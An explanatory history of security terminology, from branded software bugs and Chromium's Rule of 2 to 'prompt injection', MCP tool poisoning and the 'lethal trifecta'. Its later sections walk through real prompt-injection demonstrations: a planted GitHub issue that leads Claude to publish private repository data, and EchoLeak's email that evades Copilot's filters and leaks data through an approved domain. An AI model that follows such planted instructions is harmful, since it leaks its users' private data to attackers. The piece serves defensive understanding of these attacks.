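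Academic research offers better evidence on publicity than on branding. *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* used records from two vulnerability databases and found that disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* suggests that a simple comparison of famous and obscure bugs could mislead, because patching speed varies by product. Organisations fixed half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products within 22 days, but took more than 900 days to fix half of those in SAP and Linux software. A fair test would compare branded and unbranded flaws of similar severity in the same product, and none of these studies does that.

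### The argument over branding

People remember the name Heartbleed more easily than CVE-2014-0160, its number in the public catalogue, and they are less likely to confuse the bug with another. A name can also help security staff get time and money. In *The Real Problem With Naming Vulnerabilities*, Miessler observes that marketing brings a bug to managers' attention, and they then make it a priority. He finds this troubling because the remedy is usually routine patching, which a company should be doing anyway.

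The attention does not always go to the worst bugs. In Axios' *How Heartbleed turned vulnerabilities into brands* (2019), Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode said that companies without a mature way to set priorities fix branded bugs first because customers ask about them. That is useful when the bug is as serious as Heartbleed, but Badlock, which arrived in 2016 with a full marketing campaign, turned out to be much less serious than its publicity implied. Shellshock, a 2014 bug that many specialists considered worse than Heartbleed, had no marketing budget, and its logo began as a joke on Twitter.

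Cris Thomas of IBM disliked branding but told Axios that his team rarely found Heartbleed or most other branded bugs any more, while it found two old Microsoft flaws "all the time". This contrast is weak evidence that names help, because the Microsoft flaws also got plenty of publicity when the worms Conficker and WannaCry spread through them. Red Hat pointed to a 2017 scan that found over 200,000 devices still vulnerable to Heartbleed. Both observations may be accurate, because Thomas was describing the systems his team tested and the scan covered the internet.

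A name can also lead people to do the wrong thing. In 2015 Venom, a bug that most experts thought hard to exploit, drew alarming headlines. The Christian Science Monitor then reported a proposal to adapt the World Health Organization's new rules for naming diseases to bugs. Those rules came out of cases such as swine flu. In 2009 Egypt ordered the slaughter of 300,000 pigs in the belief that this would help stop the disease.

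Grooten (2016), in *It's fine for vulnerabilities to have names*, took the middle position that names do no harm as long as people do not take them too seriously. In *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention*, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, answered "Maybe" to whether branding is good or bad for security overall. It explained that a brand does not make a bug technically more dangerous but does draw attention, which can force vendors to move staff from other cases to the one in the news.

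In 2020 CERT/CC tried to give vulnerabilities memorable names without making them alarming. Its experiment, Vulnonym, was a Twitter account that automatically gave each new CVE number a name consisting of an adjective and a noun, such as Privileged Ukulele for CVE-2020-16006. According to SecurityWeek's *CERT/CC Seeks to Remove Fear Element From Named Vulnerabilities*, the program used a function that turns any whole number into a unique pair of whole numbers, one to select the adjective from a list and the other to select the noun.

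Random words are not always neutral. Ctrl.blog's *The entirely predictable problems with the Vulnonym naming scheme* noted that the program had produced "Terrible Meteor". CERT/CC had a procedure for replacing offensive names, but SecurityWeek pointed out that people disagree about what is offensive. Reports differ on what the project aimed to do. Infosecurity Magazine's *CERT/CC Aims to Tackle FUD with New CVE-Naming Bot* reported that CERT/CC hoped its names would become standard. In Vumetric's *CERT/CC* (2020), Leigh Metcalf, the researcher behind the project, said it did not aim to replace the names researchers choose, only to test whether people remember names better than numbers.

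Even if Vulnonym had succeeded, names like "Privileged Ukulele" would have given programmers no clue about the bug, unlike the better security names. "SQL injection" gives a programmer some idea of what goes wrong, and "Heartbleed" at least connects a leak with the heartbeat function.

### Chromium's Rule of 2

Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds the Chrome browser, uses a short name in a different way. Its security documentation has included the Rule of 2 since 2019, according to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, and Meta later adapted the rule for AI agents. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* defines the three properties, of which a piece of code may have at most two:

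- **Untrustworthy input.** The data comes from a source that Chromium cannot verify, or its format is complicated enough for a program to make mistakes when reading it. Almost everything a browser downloads qualifies.
- **An unsafe language.** C, C++ and assembly language let a faulty program read or write memory that it should not touch. Java, Python and Rust normally prevent this.
- **High privilege.** The code runs in a process that can do whatever the user can do, such as the browser's main process. A sandboxed process, by contrast, has had most of its permissions removed.

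Heartbleed shows what can happen when all three are present. OpenSSL accepted messages from anyone, was written in C, and ran with access to a server's private keys.

Removing any one of the three takes away something the attacker needs. If hostile data reaches C++ code in a sandbox, the attacker may take over that process but can do little from there. If the data reaches privileged code in a memory-safe language, the attacker has no memory error to exploit. If privileged C++ code reads only data from a verified source, it may well contain a bug, but an outsider cannot send the data to trigger it.

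Code that follows the rule can still have other flaws, such as a mistake in deciding who may see a file. Chromium's engineers concentrated on memory errors because these caused most of their worst bugs. In March 2019, about 125 of the 130 critical bugs on their public list were obviously due to memory corruption.

Browser developers usually have less choice than the rule suggests. The slides in LeadDev's *What Your Browser Can Teach You* (2024) point out that the existing code is in C++, so developers have to keep untrustworthy input away from high privilege. Suppose Chrome needs to show an image from a website in a privileged part of the browser. PNG, a common image format, is complicated, and the C code that reads it has had memory errors. A developer can have a sandboxed process read the file and pass on only the pixels, the image's size and a few other simple values. An attacker who takes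 over the sandboxed process can still send bad values to the main browser, but the main browser has much simpler data to check, which leaves fewer chances for mistakes.

According to the documentation, the security team will generally not approve a code change or new feature that combines all three properties. The developer has to move the code into a sandbox, rewrite it in a safe language or prove cryptographically that the data comes from a trusted company. This can take a lot of work. Malwarebytes' *Google to support the use of Rust in Chromium* reports that Google allowed Rust libraries partly to give developers a simpler way to satisfy the rule. Chromium later replaced its C++ reader for JSON, a common data format, with one in Rust, which removed some violations from the privileged browser process.

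The team makes exceptions for privileged C++ code that reads certain simple or heavily tested types of data, even when the sender is untrustworthy. It also accepts some risk in the system that carries messages between Chrome's processes, because that code has to be very fast. Older code is a larger gap. An earlier version of Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* said that "a lot of code" broke the rule, and the later version still lists the networking process on Windows, which handles plenty of untrustworthy data in C++ without a sandbox by default. The team prioritizes preventing new violations and gradually fixes old ones.

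The rule's effect on attacks is unclear, because the documentation doesn't include bug counts from before and after 2019 and Chrome already had sandboxes when the team wrote the rule. Its effect on developers is easier to see, since those who have never heard of the Rule of 2 will learn about it when a reviewer rejects code that breaks it, before that code reaches users. With Heartbleed, nobody could stop an administrator who knew all about the bug from leaving a server unpatched for months.

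Google can do this because it controls what goes into Chromium. No one had similar control over the sites, printers and cameras that ran OpenSSL. Codenomicon could only try to persuade their owners, and a logo and a memorable name were reasonable ways to try.

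## Prompt injection gets a name and its meaning drifts, 2022 to 2024

Nobody had Google's kind of control over the applications that developers began building on GPT-3 in 2022. When a startup called Preamble found that users could take over such an application by typing text into it, the company wrote privately to OpenAI, which made the model. Four months later, Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" on his blog.

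### Who found the flaw and who named it

Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reproduces the company's first email to OpenAI, dated 3 May 2022. Preamble researcher Jon Cefalu had found the flaw while using GPT-3 to sort text into categories. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble sent more examples the next day. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article on the subject hosted by PrivacyTools, Preamble called the problem "command injection". The company kept its report private until 22 September.

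The attack still worked on 11 September, after the report to OpenAI, when Riley Goodside posted several examples on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt instead, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Willison wrote his post the next day.

Several people can claim some of the credit. In a 23 September comment on *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), a post by the well-known security writer Schneier, Cefalu said that he had been first. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), a post for the security firm NCC Group, credited Cefalu with reporting the flaw and Goodside with making it public.

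Willison has always been clear that he did not discover prompt injection. He noticed people discussing an attack that had no name and, since he had a blog, decided to try naming it. The Economist gave a slightly different account, saying that he "and others independently coined" the term in the summer of 2022. Willison (2025) quotes the passage in *Why AI systems might never be secure*, and it does not identify the others. Preamble is the most likely candidate, but its *5 Years of Defending AI* credits Willison with the name and Preamble with the discovery.

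Willison named the attack after SQL injection because in both cases a program joins its own commands to untrusted text. The comparison also suggested a remedy, some equivalent of the parameterised query, but the attempts Willison recorded in his post did not go well. Goodside proposed putting the user's text inside quotation marks, in a fixed format. Brian Mastenbrook got past this with text that imitated the end of one translation and the start of another. A database has an exact rule for where quoted text ends, whereas GPT-3 only tended to treat the marks as a boundary. Niel Thiart then pointed out that OpenAI already offered a version of GPT-3 with separate fields for the instruction and the input. This resembled a parameterised query, but the model still followed instructions in the input field.

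By 16 September, Willison (2022) was less amused than he had been. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and cross-site scripting but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

The name spread within days. On 15 September, Twitter users took over a GPT-3 bot run by Remoteli.io, a remote jobs site. They got it to repeat ridiculous phrases and, in one case, to threaten the US president. Hundreds of people joined in before the bot shut down. A news report on the episode, kept in the AI Incident Database, already used the phrase "prompt injection attack". Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) repeated both the name and the SQL comparison the day after the hijacking.

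### An attacker who is not the user

In all these cases the attacker was the person typing. The developer lost control of the application, but nobody else's data was at stake.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier models had controlled inputs and outputs, but a model inside a modern application receives arbitrary text from elsewhere and can call other services. An attacker can therefore target the application's users remotely. The researchers called this "indirect prompt injection". They used established principles of computer security to classify the possible attacks, and demonstrated some of them on applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot.

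The extra word is useful because it points to an attacker other than the user. A developer who thinks only about users can assume that anyone who misuses an email assistant puts only their own mailbox at risk.

Microsoft's security staff also call indirect prompt injection XPIA, short for "cross-prompt injection attack". Willison (2025) first came across the term in January 2025 and found little sign of it outside the company. An unfamiliar acronym has the advantage that readers can't guess its meaning, though they may still guess at the words it stands for. CyberInsider's *Microsoft Copilot for Word vulnerable to self-propagating worm-like attack*, on an outside researcher's findings, expands it as "cross-domain prompt injection attacks". Microsoft switches between terms. In July 2025 Microsoft (2025) publicly explained its defences against "indirect prompt injection", and Microsoft's *AI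 Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) used XPIA the following February.

### OWASP's list for language models

Many more developers learned of prompt injection through OWASP, whose Top Ten had already publicised older web flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means* reports that Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at Contrast Security, wrote the first version of a list for language model applications by himself over one weekend in spring 2023. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson recalls collecting papers and blog posts, summarising them with ChatGPT and asking it for a draft in the format of the web list.

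OWASP approved the project in May. According to OWASP (2023), a team of nearly 500 experts wrote up 43 threats and voted until ten remained, with prompt injection at the top. John Sotiropoulos, a member of the core group, told Infosecurity Magazine that developers will face prompt injection whatever model they use and however they use it. By July the US Department of Health and Human Services had cited a draft of the list in an advisory on AI and security.

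OWASP's definition of prompt injection kept changing. In the draft of 1 July 2023, OWASP (2023) described it as crafted input that manipulates a model, either directly or through a "poisoned" data source. The version of 16 October gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. Real Python notes that the 2025 edition, announced in November 2024 (OWASP, 2024), instead made jailbreaking a form of prompt injection in which the model disregards its safety rules entirely. SC Media reports that OWASP by then defined prompt injection as any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. In the 2026 edition, the input may come from a legitimate user, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

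Willison's definition required a program that combined trusted and untrusted text. Under the latest OWASP wording, a customer who accidentally confuses a chatbot has carried out a prompt injection. SC Media reasonably saw the 2025 edition as an improvement because it distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect injection, though OWASP had listed both kinds since its first draft.

OWASP's advice was better than its definition. The July draft recommended cleaning the input, which programmers had once tried against SQL injection. By October OWASP had dropped that recommendation and stated that there was no fool-proof prevention within the model. It advised developers to treat the model as an untrusted user with as few permissions as possible, and to have the application ask the user before actions such as sending or deleting an email. It also used Hardy's 1988 term "confused deputy"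 to describe a model under indirect attack. Developers who followed OWASP's advice would have built a safer product even if they misunderstood what prompt injection was.

### How the meaning drifted

People who missed the allusion to SQL injection took the name to mean injecting a bad prompt into a chatbot.

That was a reasonable guess, given what made the news. The first famous case involved a Twitter bot that wrote silly things. The Economist recounts that the delivery company DPD turned off its customer service bot in January 2024 after customers got it to reply with foul language. Both incidents fit Willison's definition, since a stranger's text overrode the company's instructions. But a developer who read about them would have learned only that prompt injection embarrasses companies, and not that attackers could use it to steal email.

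In 2006 the programmer Martin Fowler coined the term "semantic diffusion" for this kind of change. In the definition Willison quotes, it happens when a word with a good original definition spreads through a wider community "in a way that weakens that definition". Fowler compared it to the telephone game, in which players whisper a message from one to the next. It affects popular terms most, because more people pass them on without checking the original definition. In March 2025 Willison wrote that he had watched this happen to "prompt injection" over the previous couple of years.

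Specialists also got the term wrong. About 14 months after naming the attack, Willison discussed Meta's newly released Purple Llama, a set of safety tools and guidance for developers using Meta's models, in the RedMonk interview *Simon Willison on Industry's Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. A 27-page paper in the release mentioned prompt injection once, describing it as an attempt to get around content restrictions, and none of the tools addressed the attack. Willison suspected that Meta had left prompt injection out because the company did not know how to fix it.

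Schulhoff (2024) admitted to a similar mistake in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*. He wrote for Learn Prompting, a site that teaches people to use language models, and had always thought jailbreaking was a kind of prompt injection. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts the online discussion that changed his mind. Goodside had presented an attack that used invisible text, a user called Pliny the Prompter questioned whether it was prompt injection, and Willison explained the difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking.

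Some companies kept prompt injection and jailbreaking apart. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes them as distinct techniques, each of which can help the other succeed. But Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* criticizes vendors for selling "prompt injection protection" without specifying whether it covers jailbreaks, planted text or both. It adds that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Pillar Security sees some logic in this, because both attacks use crafted input to change what a model does. Fowler's idea doesn't quite fit here, since the people who maintain these lists chose the broader category deliberately. Willison wishes more people would look the term up, but those who do may now find the lists' definition instead of his.

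"Cross-site scripting" also outgrew its original definition, but web developers could still deal with the new cases by controlling how a page handles text. Broadening "prompt injection" to include jailbreaking is more of a problem because the two call for different defences. Model makers fight jailbreaking by training the model, and Willison told RedMonk that an occasional failure does limited damage. With prompt injection, he argued, a defence that works 99 per cent of the time is not enough to protect private data, because attackers will keep trying until they find the remaining 1 per cent, and may then share it with thousands of others.

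Developers who confused the two could leave the problem to model makers. Some people even accused those who warned about prompt injection of wanting to censor models.

### Thirteen leaks in two years

While people argued about the term, researchers kept finding the same leak in new products. Willison's list begins with ChatGPT in April 2023 and its plugins in May, followed by Google Bard in November and the writing assistant Writer.com in December. The 2024 entries are:

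- Amazon Q in January
- Google NotebookLM in April
- GitHub Copilot Chat in June
- Google AI Studio, Microsoft Copilot and Slack in August
- Mistral's Le Chat in October
- xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude app for iOS in December

Attackers often sent stolen data out through the address of an image, and vendors usually responded by restricting where images could be loaded from. Johann Rehberger reported the problem in Bing Chat in 2023, and he recalls in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* that Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address it. OpenAI was slower. When Willison spoke to RedMonk, shortly before OpenAI introduced its image check, the company had turned down several requests to block outside images in ChatGPT because it did not consider such images a problem.

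These restrictions were easy to get slightly wrong. Google had limited Bard to images from Google's own domains, but its Apps Script service lets customers host small programs at a Google address. A researcher used it to host a program that collected data, and Bard's rule allowed the request to that program. Google closed that route when it learned of the attack.

In the Microsoft 365 Copilot leak of August 2024, instructions in an email or shared document got Copilot to search for more of the user's messages without asking, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*. Copilot then used invisible characters to hide what it found in a link. The data left when the user clicked the link, so the attack did not need an image. Rehberger had reported the full attack in February. Microsoft has since patched the vulnerability, according to Security Magazine's *Microsoft vulnerability that could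 enable data theft is now patched*.

The later attack on the same product needed no click and sent data out through an approved Microsoft domain. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of that attack, the planted text also evaded Microsoft's prompt-injection filters and its system for removing links.

Blocking a route for stealing data is still worthwhile, because an attacker who can't get the data out gains much less, but it does not help against planted text that has another purpose. In 2024, for example, as Willison noted, Rehberger attacked a demonstration version of Claude that could operate a computer, using a web page that asked it to download and launch a program.

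### What the name changed

The leaks are poor evidence that the name improved practice. Vendors acted after a researcher showed them that their own product leaked, and they would probably have done the same whatever he called it. OWASP's October 2023 list described the image leak under "Prompt Injection", yet apps from Mistral, xAI and Anthropic still had leaks of this general kind a year later.

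The name was much better at drawing attention. Preamble's term "command injection" reached hardly anyone outside OpenAI for four months, while "prompt injection" was in the news within a week and at the top of OWASP's list within a year. It also gave researchers a common term for bugs in very different products, so someone who found a leak in Slack could look up how Google had dealt with one in Bard.

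A developer who searched for "prompt injection" in 2023 would have learned that nobody knew how to prevent it reliably, whereas a search for "SQL injection" in 2004 would have turned up a fix, the parameterised query. Willison told RedMonk that if he found a prompt injection flaw in somebody's application, he couldn't tell them what to change. A better name would not have solved that, but the comparison with SQL injection may have encouraged people to expect a fix, an objection Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later raised.

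Microsoft provides the best evidence that a name for this threat influenced a product. Willison (2025) noted that Copilot apparently had classifiers, programs that try to recognise what Microsoft calls XPIA attacks. Engineers who build a filter for XPIA clearly have indirect prompt injection in mind. But a classifier has to judge each text, unlike the one-time codes that stop request forgery, and the EchoLeak attack got past Copilot's classifiers.

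It is harder to judge whether the attention matched the danger. OWASP (2026) released the third edition of its list in August 2026 and later reported more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection again ranked first, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs.

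For the first time, OWASP also compared its experts' vote with recorded incidents. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten if the risks had been ranked by number of incidents alone.

OWASP attributed the low count to teams working hard to prevent prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried prompt injection or victims didn't notice it. The categories also overlap, so an incident that began with planted text may be recorded as a data leak. But OWASP's definition is now so broad that it should have raised the count, if the classifiers followed it.

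Willison's impression was that there were few serious attacks, at least in the early years. In the RedMonk interview he said he knew of many demonstrations but of nobody who had lost money, and he doubted that people would take the problem seriously until an attack made headlines. In September 2025 he was still telling The Economist that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". Prompt injection had a name and a growing collection of demonstrations, but it lacked the decade of breaches that SQL injection had to persuade developers.

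## The "lethal trifecta" is coined and spreads, April to September 2025

Until 2025, most of the demonstrations attacked products whose makers had chosen the tools, so a maker who learned of a leak could block the route the data had taken. MCP took away much of that control because a user could connect an assistant to one company's mail server, another company's database and a hobbyist's text-messaging program, without any of the three makers knowing about the other two. Willison warned that once people mix tools themselves, "there's nothing those vendors can do to protect you".

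An agent's tools can also change while it is working, because it queries each server at run time to find out what the server offers. Embrace The Red's *MCP* identifies this as the main difference from earlier ways of connecting tools. All the servers' tool descriptions go into the same prompt, where text from one server can affect how the model uses another.

### Names for dishonest tools

*MCP Security Notification*, published by the Zurich security company Invariant Labs on 1 April 2025, introduced three names for attacks by a malicious MCP server.

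Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a tool's description. The model reads the whole description to learn how to use the tool, but most users see only a name or a short summary. Invariant's example was a tool that adds two numbers and has an extra field for a side note. Its description told the model to copy the user's private login key into that field and to distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. When the researchers tried this in the popular programming assistant Cursor, it asked the user to approve the call but did not display the key it was about to send.

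In a rug pull, a term from cryptocurrency fraud, the server shows a harmless tool description and, once the user has approved it, replaces it with a malicious one. In shadowing, one server's description changes how the model uses a different server's tool. Invariant connected Cursor to a legitimate email tool and a malicious adding tool whose description contained a false rule about email. The emails went to the attacker no matter which recipient the user named, and the adding tool did not have to run for this to work.

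Rug pulls have a fairly simple remedy. The assistant can store a fingerprint of each description when the user approves it and refuse to continue if the fingerprint changes. This doesn't help if the first description was already malicious. For that case, Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full text and putting stricter boundaries between servers.

The names spread within days, but it became unclear who had coined them. *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, an article published under the name Elena Cross, repeated them. In a discussion of the article on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant claimed credit for all three names. Other readers suspected that an AI had written the article and that Cross did not exist.

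A sceptic in the same discussion argued that a malicious server on the user's own computer can read the login key without tricking a model. That is true, but a remote server receives only what the assistant sends it, so its owner would have to trick the model to get the key.

Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, described another Invariant demonstration, which used a legitimate WhatsApp server and a malicious one that offered a fact of the day. The malicious server later changed its description, and the assistant then sent the user's message history to the attacker. Willison pointed out that the attacker might not need the malicious server, because a stranger could put the instructions in a WhatsApp message. Invariant's three names all refer to attacks that use a malicious tool, so none of them fits that case. In the same post, published on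 9 April, Willison called the mixture of private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out a "toxic combination", but he had not yet coined the term "lethal trifecta".

### An issue, a private repository and a pull request

The best-known example involving tools that were not themselves malicious came on 26 May. Programmers use GitHub to store code in public or private repositories, and anyone can report a problem with a public repository by filing an "issue". GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent act on the user's behalf to read issues, access repositories and create "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code.

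Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the attack. The researchers set up a user with several private repositories and a public one that contained a simple Pacman game. Acting as the attacker, they filed an issue on the game, in which they complained that its author deserved more recognition and asked for a section about the author and a list of the author's other projects. The user then asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude read the planted one, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The information included the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

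The attack has all three parts of Willison's combination: the issue is the untrusted content, the private repositories hold the private data, and the pull request exposes that data. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reported that the demonstration did not use a bug in the server, and Invariant concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching it. Claude's desktop app asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant noted that many choose "always allow" and stop checking.

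As a remedy, Invariant proposed a deterministic control, which it sold as part of a product. Ordinary code compares the repository in each tool call with the one in the previous call and stops the agent if they differ. An agent that can open only one repository per session can't carry data from a private repository to a public one, but it also can't do legitimate work that involves both.

Several programmers in the Hacker News thread *GitHub MCP exploited* blamed the user for giving the agent a token, or access key, that opened every repository. GitHub also offers tokens that open only one, which would have stopped this attack. Beurer-Kellner replied that people want general agents that they don't have to unlock one repository at a time. Others admitted that they had given up on GitHub's long list of permissions and granted everything. Restricted tokens will not protect many people when even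 experienced programmers find them too tedious to set up.

Invariant called the pattern a "toxic agent flow". Willison linked to the report the same day, in a post with the same title, and called this "the lethal trifecta for prompt injection". It was the first time he used the phrase on his blog.

### Removing one of the three

Willison defined the term in full on 16 June. An agent has the lethal trifecta if it combines:

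- access to private data, which is one of the most common reasons for giving an agent tools
- exposure to untrusted content, by any route that lets an attacker's text or images reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data

An attacker needs all three to steal data. A commenter in *GitHub MCP exploited* had already checked this by removing them one at a time. Without untrusted content, an attacker cannot give the model instructions. Without external communication, planted text may take over the agent but cannot make it send the data out. Without private data, there is nothing to steal. The commenter proposed a "cardinal rule of agent design", under which a model may have at most two of the three in one session. In his August talk, Willison said explicitly that removing any one "leg" is enough to prevent the attack.

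However, an agent has to lack one of the three capabilities for the whole session. An agent that reads a stranger's email in the morning and opens the payroll file in the afternoon has combined untrusted text with private data if the email is still in its prompt. The commenter would treat an agent as "poisoned" once it has read an outsider's text. If it then opened private data, the harness would cut off its internet access until someone cleared the prompt. MCP did not seem to provide the tools to enforce this.

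The three conditions make theft possible but not certain, because models do not behave the same way every time and may ignore the planted text. Willison gave the attacker a "very good chance" of success. He dismissed "guardrail" products marketed as catching 95 per cent of attacks, as he had already done with defences that work 99 per cent of the time.

The definition gave developers and users a change they could make, which the term "prompt injection" had not. They could list what an agent can read and where it can send data, then remove one of the three elements, without having to estimate how easily the model could be tricked.

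Removing any of the three abilities can make an agent less useful. One of the main developers of GitHub's server raised this objection with Willison. A programmer working on private code may want the agent to check whether a public library has a known bug, which requires reading issues written by strangers. The developer thought this risk might be reasonable for someone who checks each action, but not for someone who lets an agent run unattended.

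Willison also noted that the trifecta covers only data theft. If an agent can delete files or spend money, exposure to untrusted content might be enough by itself to cause harm, even if no private data leaves. For that wider danger he recommended a stricter principle from a paper on design patterns for agents: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

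### EchoLeak and other cases

EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that required no click from the user, became public in June 2025. The security company Aim Labs had reported it to Microsoft in January. The blog page *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes Willison's account of how it worked.

Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the company's emails and documents and adding relevant passages to the prompt. The attacker sent an email with passages on many common workplace subjects, such as leave of absence, so that an ordinary question would probably retrieve one. The attacker addressed the email's instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, which got the email past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. The instructions were to put the most sensitive information available into a web address.

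Microsoft had also tried to stop Copilot from sending data to outsiders. Copilot removed links and images that pointed to unapproved sites, but its programmers had overlooked a less common way of writing them. The attacker used this to insert an image with an address on an approved Microsoft Teams domain. When Copilot displayed the image, that address forwarded the data to the attacker's site. In the email, the attacker also told the reader never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot left the email out of its answer.

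Willison's posts include several similar attacks from the same months, all of them demonstrations by researchers.

| Target, 2025 | Untrusted content | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server, May | Issue on a public repository | Private repositories | Pull request on the public repository |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, June | Email | Emails and documents | Image address, forwarded by a Microsoft domain |
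| Atlassian's MCP server, June | Support ticket | Internal company data | Reply on the ticket |
| Supabase's database server, July | Support ticket | Table of access tokens | New message on the ticket |
| Cursor connected to Jira, August | Support email that became a ticket | Login token in the code | Request to the attacker's site |
| Notion's agents, September | Hidden text in a PDF | List of clients | Web search for an address containing the data |
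| Salesforce's Agentforce, September | Form for sales enquiries | Customers' email addresses | Image from an expired domain that the researchers had bought |

In the GitHub, Atlassian and Supabase cases, one server provided all three capabilities, so even a user who was careful about combining servers would have been exposed. The route for stealing data was often one that few people would think of as external communication. For example, when an agent replies to a support ticket as intended, the attacker who filed the ticket can read the reply.

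Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, which prevents the agent from writing to the ticket. Cursor's makers advised users to connect only to servers with trusted content. Willison thought untrusted content was the harder part of the trifecta to remove, because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. In August GitHub (2025) began checking its server's traffic with public repositories for passwords and similar secrets, though other private information, such as a salary or a travel plan, would presumably still get through.

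### Names that travelled less

Aim Labs proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened in EchoLeak, where an outsider's email could refer to other material in the model's prompt and take information from it. Willison did not think this was new or needed its own term, because models have never been able to take account of where text came from. The term describes the failure accurately, perhaps more so than "lethal trifecta", which only describes the conditions for it. But every model that reads text from mixed sources is open to a scope violation, so the term doesn't help a developer decide which products to worry about.

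The security company Cato called its Atlassian attack "Living off AI". The name seems to be a play on "living off the land", security slang for attacking with software already installed on the victim's machine. Cato's attacker similarly uses an employee's agent. Readers who don't know the slang could easily think the name means making a living from AI.

Neither name, nor Invariant's "toxic agent flow", seems to have spread as widely as Willison's, although nobody appears to have counted. A security company that names an attack usually wants to draw attention to one report, and often to a product as well. Willison had a popular blog and no product to sell against the attack, and he applied his term to each new case, whatever its finders had called it. This also makes his blog a poor measure of how widely others adopted the term. His description of Cato's attack as a "classic trifecta", for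 example, is his own wording rather than Cato's.

### A name nobody can guess

Willison explained his choice of name in his talk to a security meetup in the San Francisco area on 6 August. Many people had wrongly guessed what "prompt injection" meant, so he wanted a name without an obvious meaning. A trifecta is a bet on the first three horses in a race, so people can tell from the new name that there are three dangerous things, but not what they are. He hoped they would search for the answer and find his description.

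The term "lethal trifecta" is nearly as uninformative as the random names CERT/CC once generated for bugs, but it has the advantage that listeners can tell something is missing.

The name spread over about four months. On the day Willison published his definition, *We're starting to see more awareness of prompt injection as a vulnerability* (2025), in the newsletter Bits and Bobs, recommended his earlier post on EchoLeak. It also reported that Hacker News commenters were beginning to see how hard language models are to secure, where many used to blame the user. Awareness was therefore already growing before most people could have heard the new name, and the attacks themselves probably caused much of that growth.

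Conffab, a site for web developers, linked to the definition on 10 July and to the talk on 15 August. Between those dates, Willison discussed the trifecta on the podcast *Screaming in the Cloud* and predicted a major breach within six months. The term reached its largest new audience on 22 September, when The Economist used "lethal trifecta" in the subtitle of an article on AI security. Willison, who had spoken to the writer, called the article the clearest explanation he had seen in a mainstream publication. The Economist criticized companies for releasing powerful new tools with all three parts built in. Notion had released such a tool days earlier, and a researcher demonstrated the leak the day after the release.

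The Economist returned to the subject that week with a leader, reprinted as *Large Language Models and how to stop AI’s ‘lethal trifecta’*. It advised AI engineers to imitate Victorian bridge builders, who built in extra strength because they could not rely on the quality of their iron. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”*, agreed that software built on unpredictable models needs some tolerance for failure but rejected such tolerance as a defence against attackers.

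He had the better argument. Extra girders make a bridge safer because their flaws are mostly independent, but an attacker looks for a system's weakest part and can try hundreds of versions of a planted text. As a commenter in *GitHub MCP exploited* observed, most companies also use one of a few leading models, so a text that works against one company will often work against another. The leader used Willison's term in its headline but recommended something quite different from removing one of the trifecta's three elements.

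### How well the meaning held

Willison later judged that "lethal trifecta" had resisted semantic diffusion much better than "prompt injection". The published definitions support him, at least on the three conditions. A contributor to the Straight Dope message board thread *Can AI Ever Be Secure?* copied The Economist's list, which matches the original. *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (Murrell, 2025) repeated both the conditions and the advice to avoid combining them.

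Writers were less careful about what follows from the conditions. AI Agent Knowledge Base's *The Lethal Trifecta* lists them correctly but says they make agents critically vulnerable to prompt injection. Prompt injection can still work on an agent that has no private data and no way to send anything out, though the agent can't leak secrets. Krohn (2025), in *The “Lethal Trifecta”*, introduced them as three factors that may mean agents "will never be safe in production", but left out that an agent with only two of the three is safe from this kind of theft. Conffab presented the trifecta as a problem of developing with MCP, although most of the early leaks on Willison's list happened before MCP existed.

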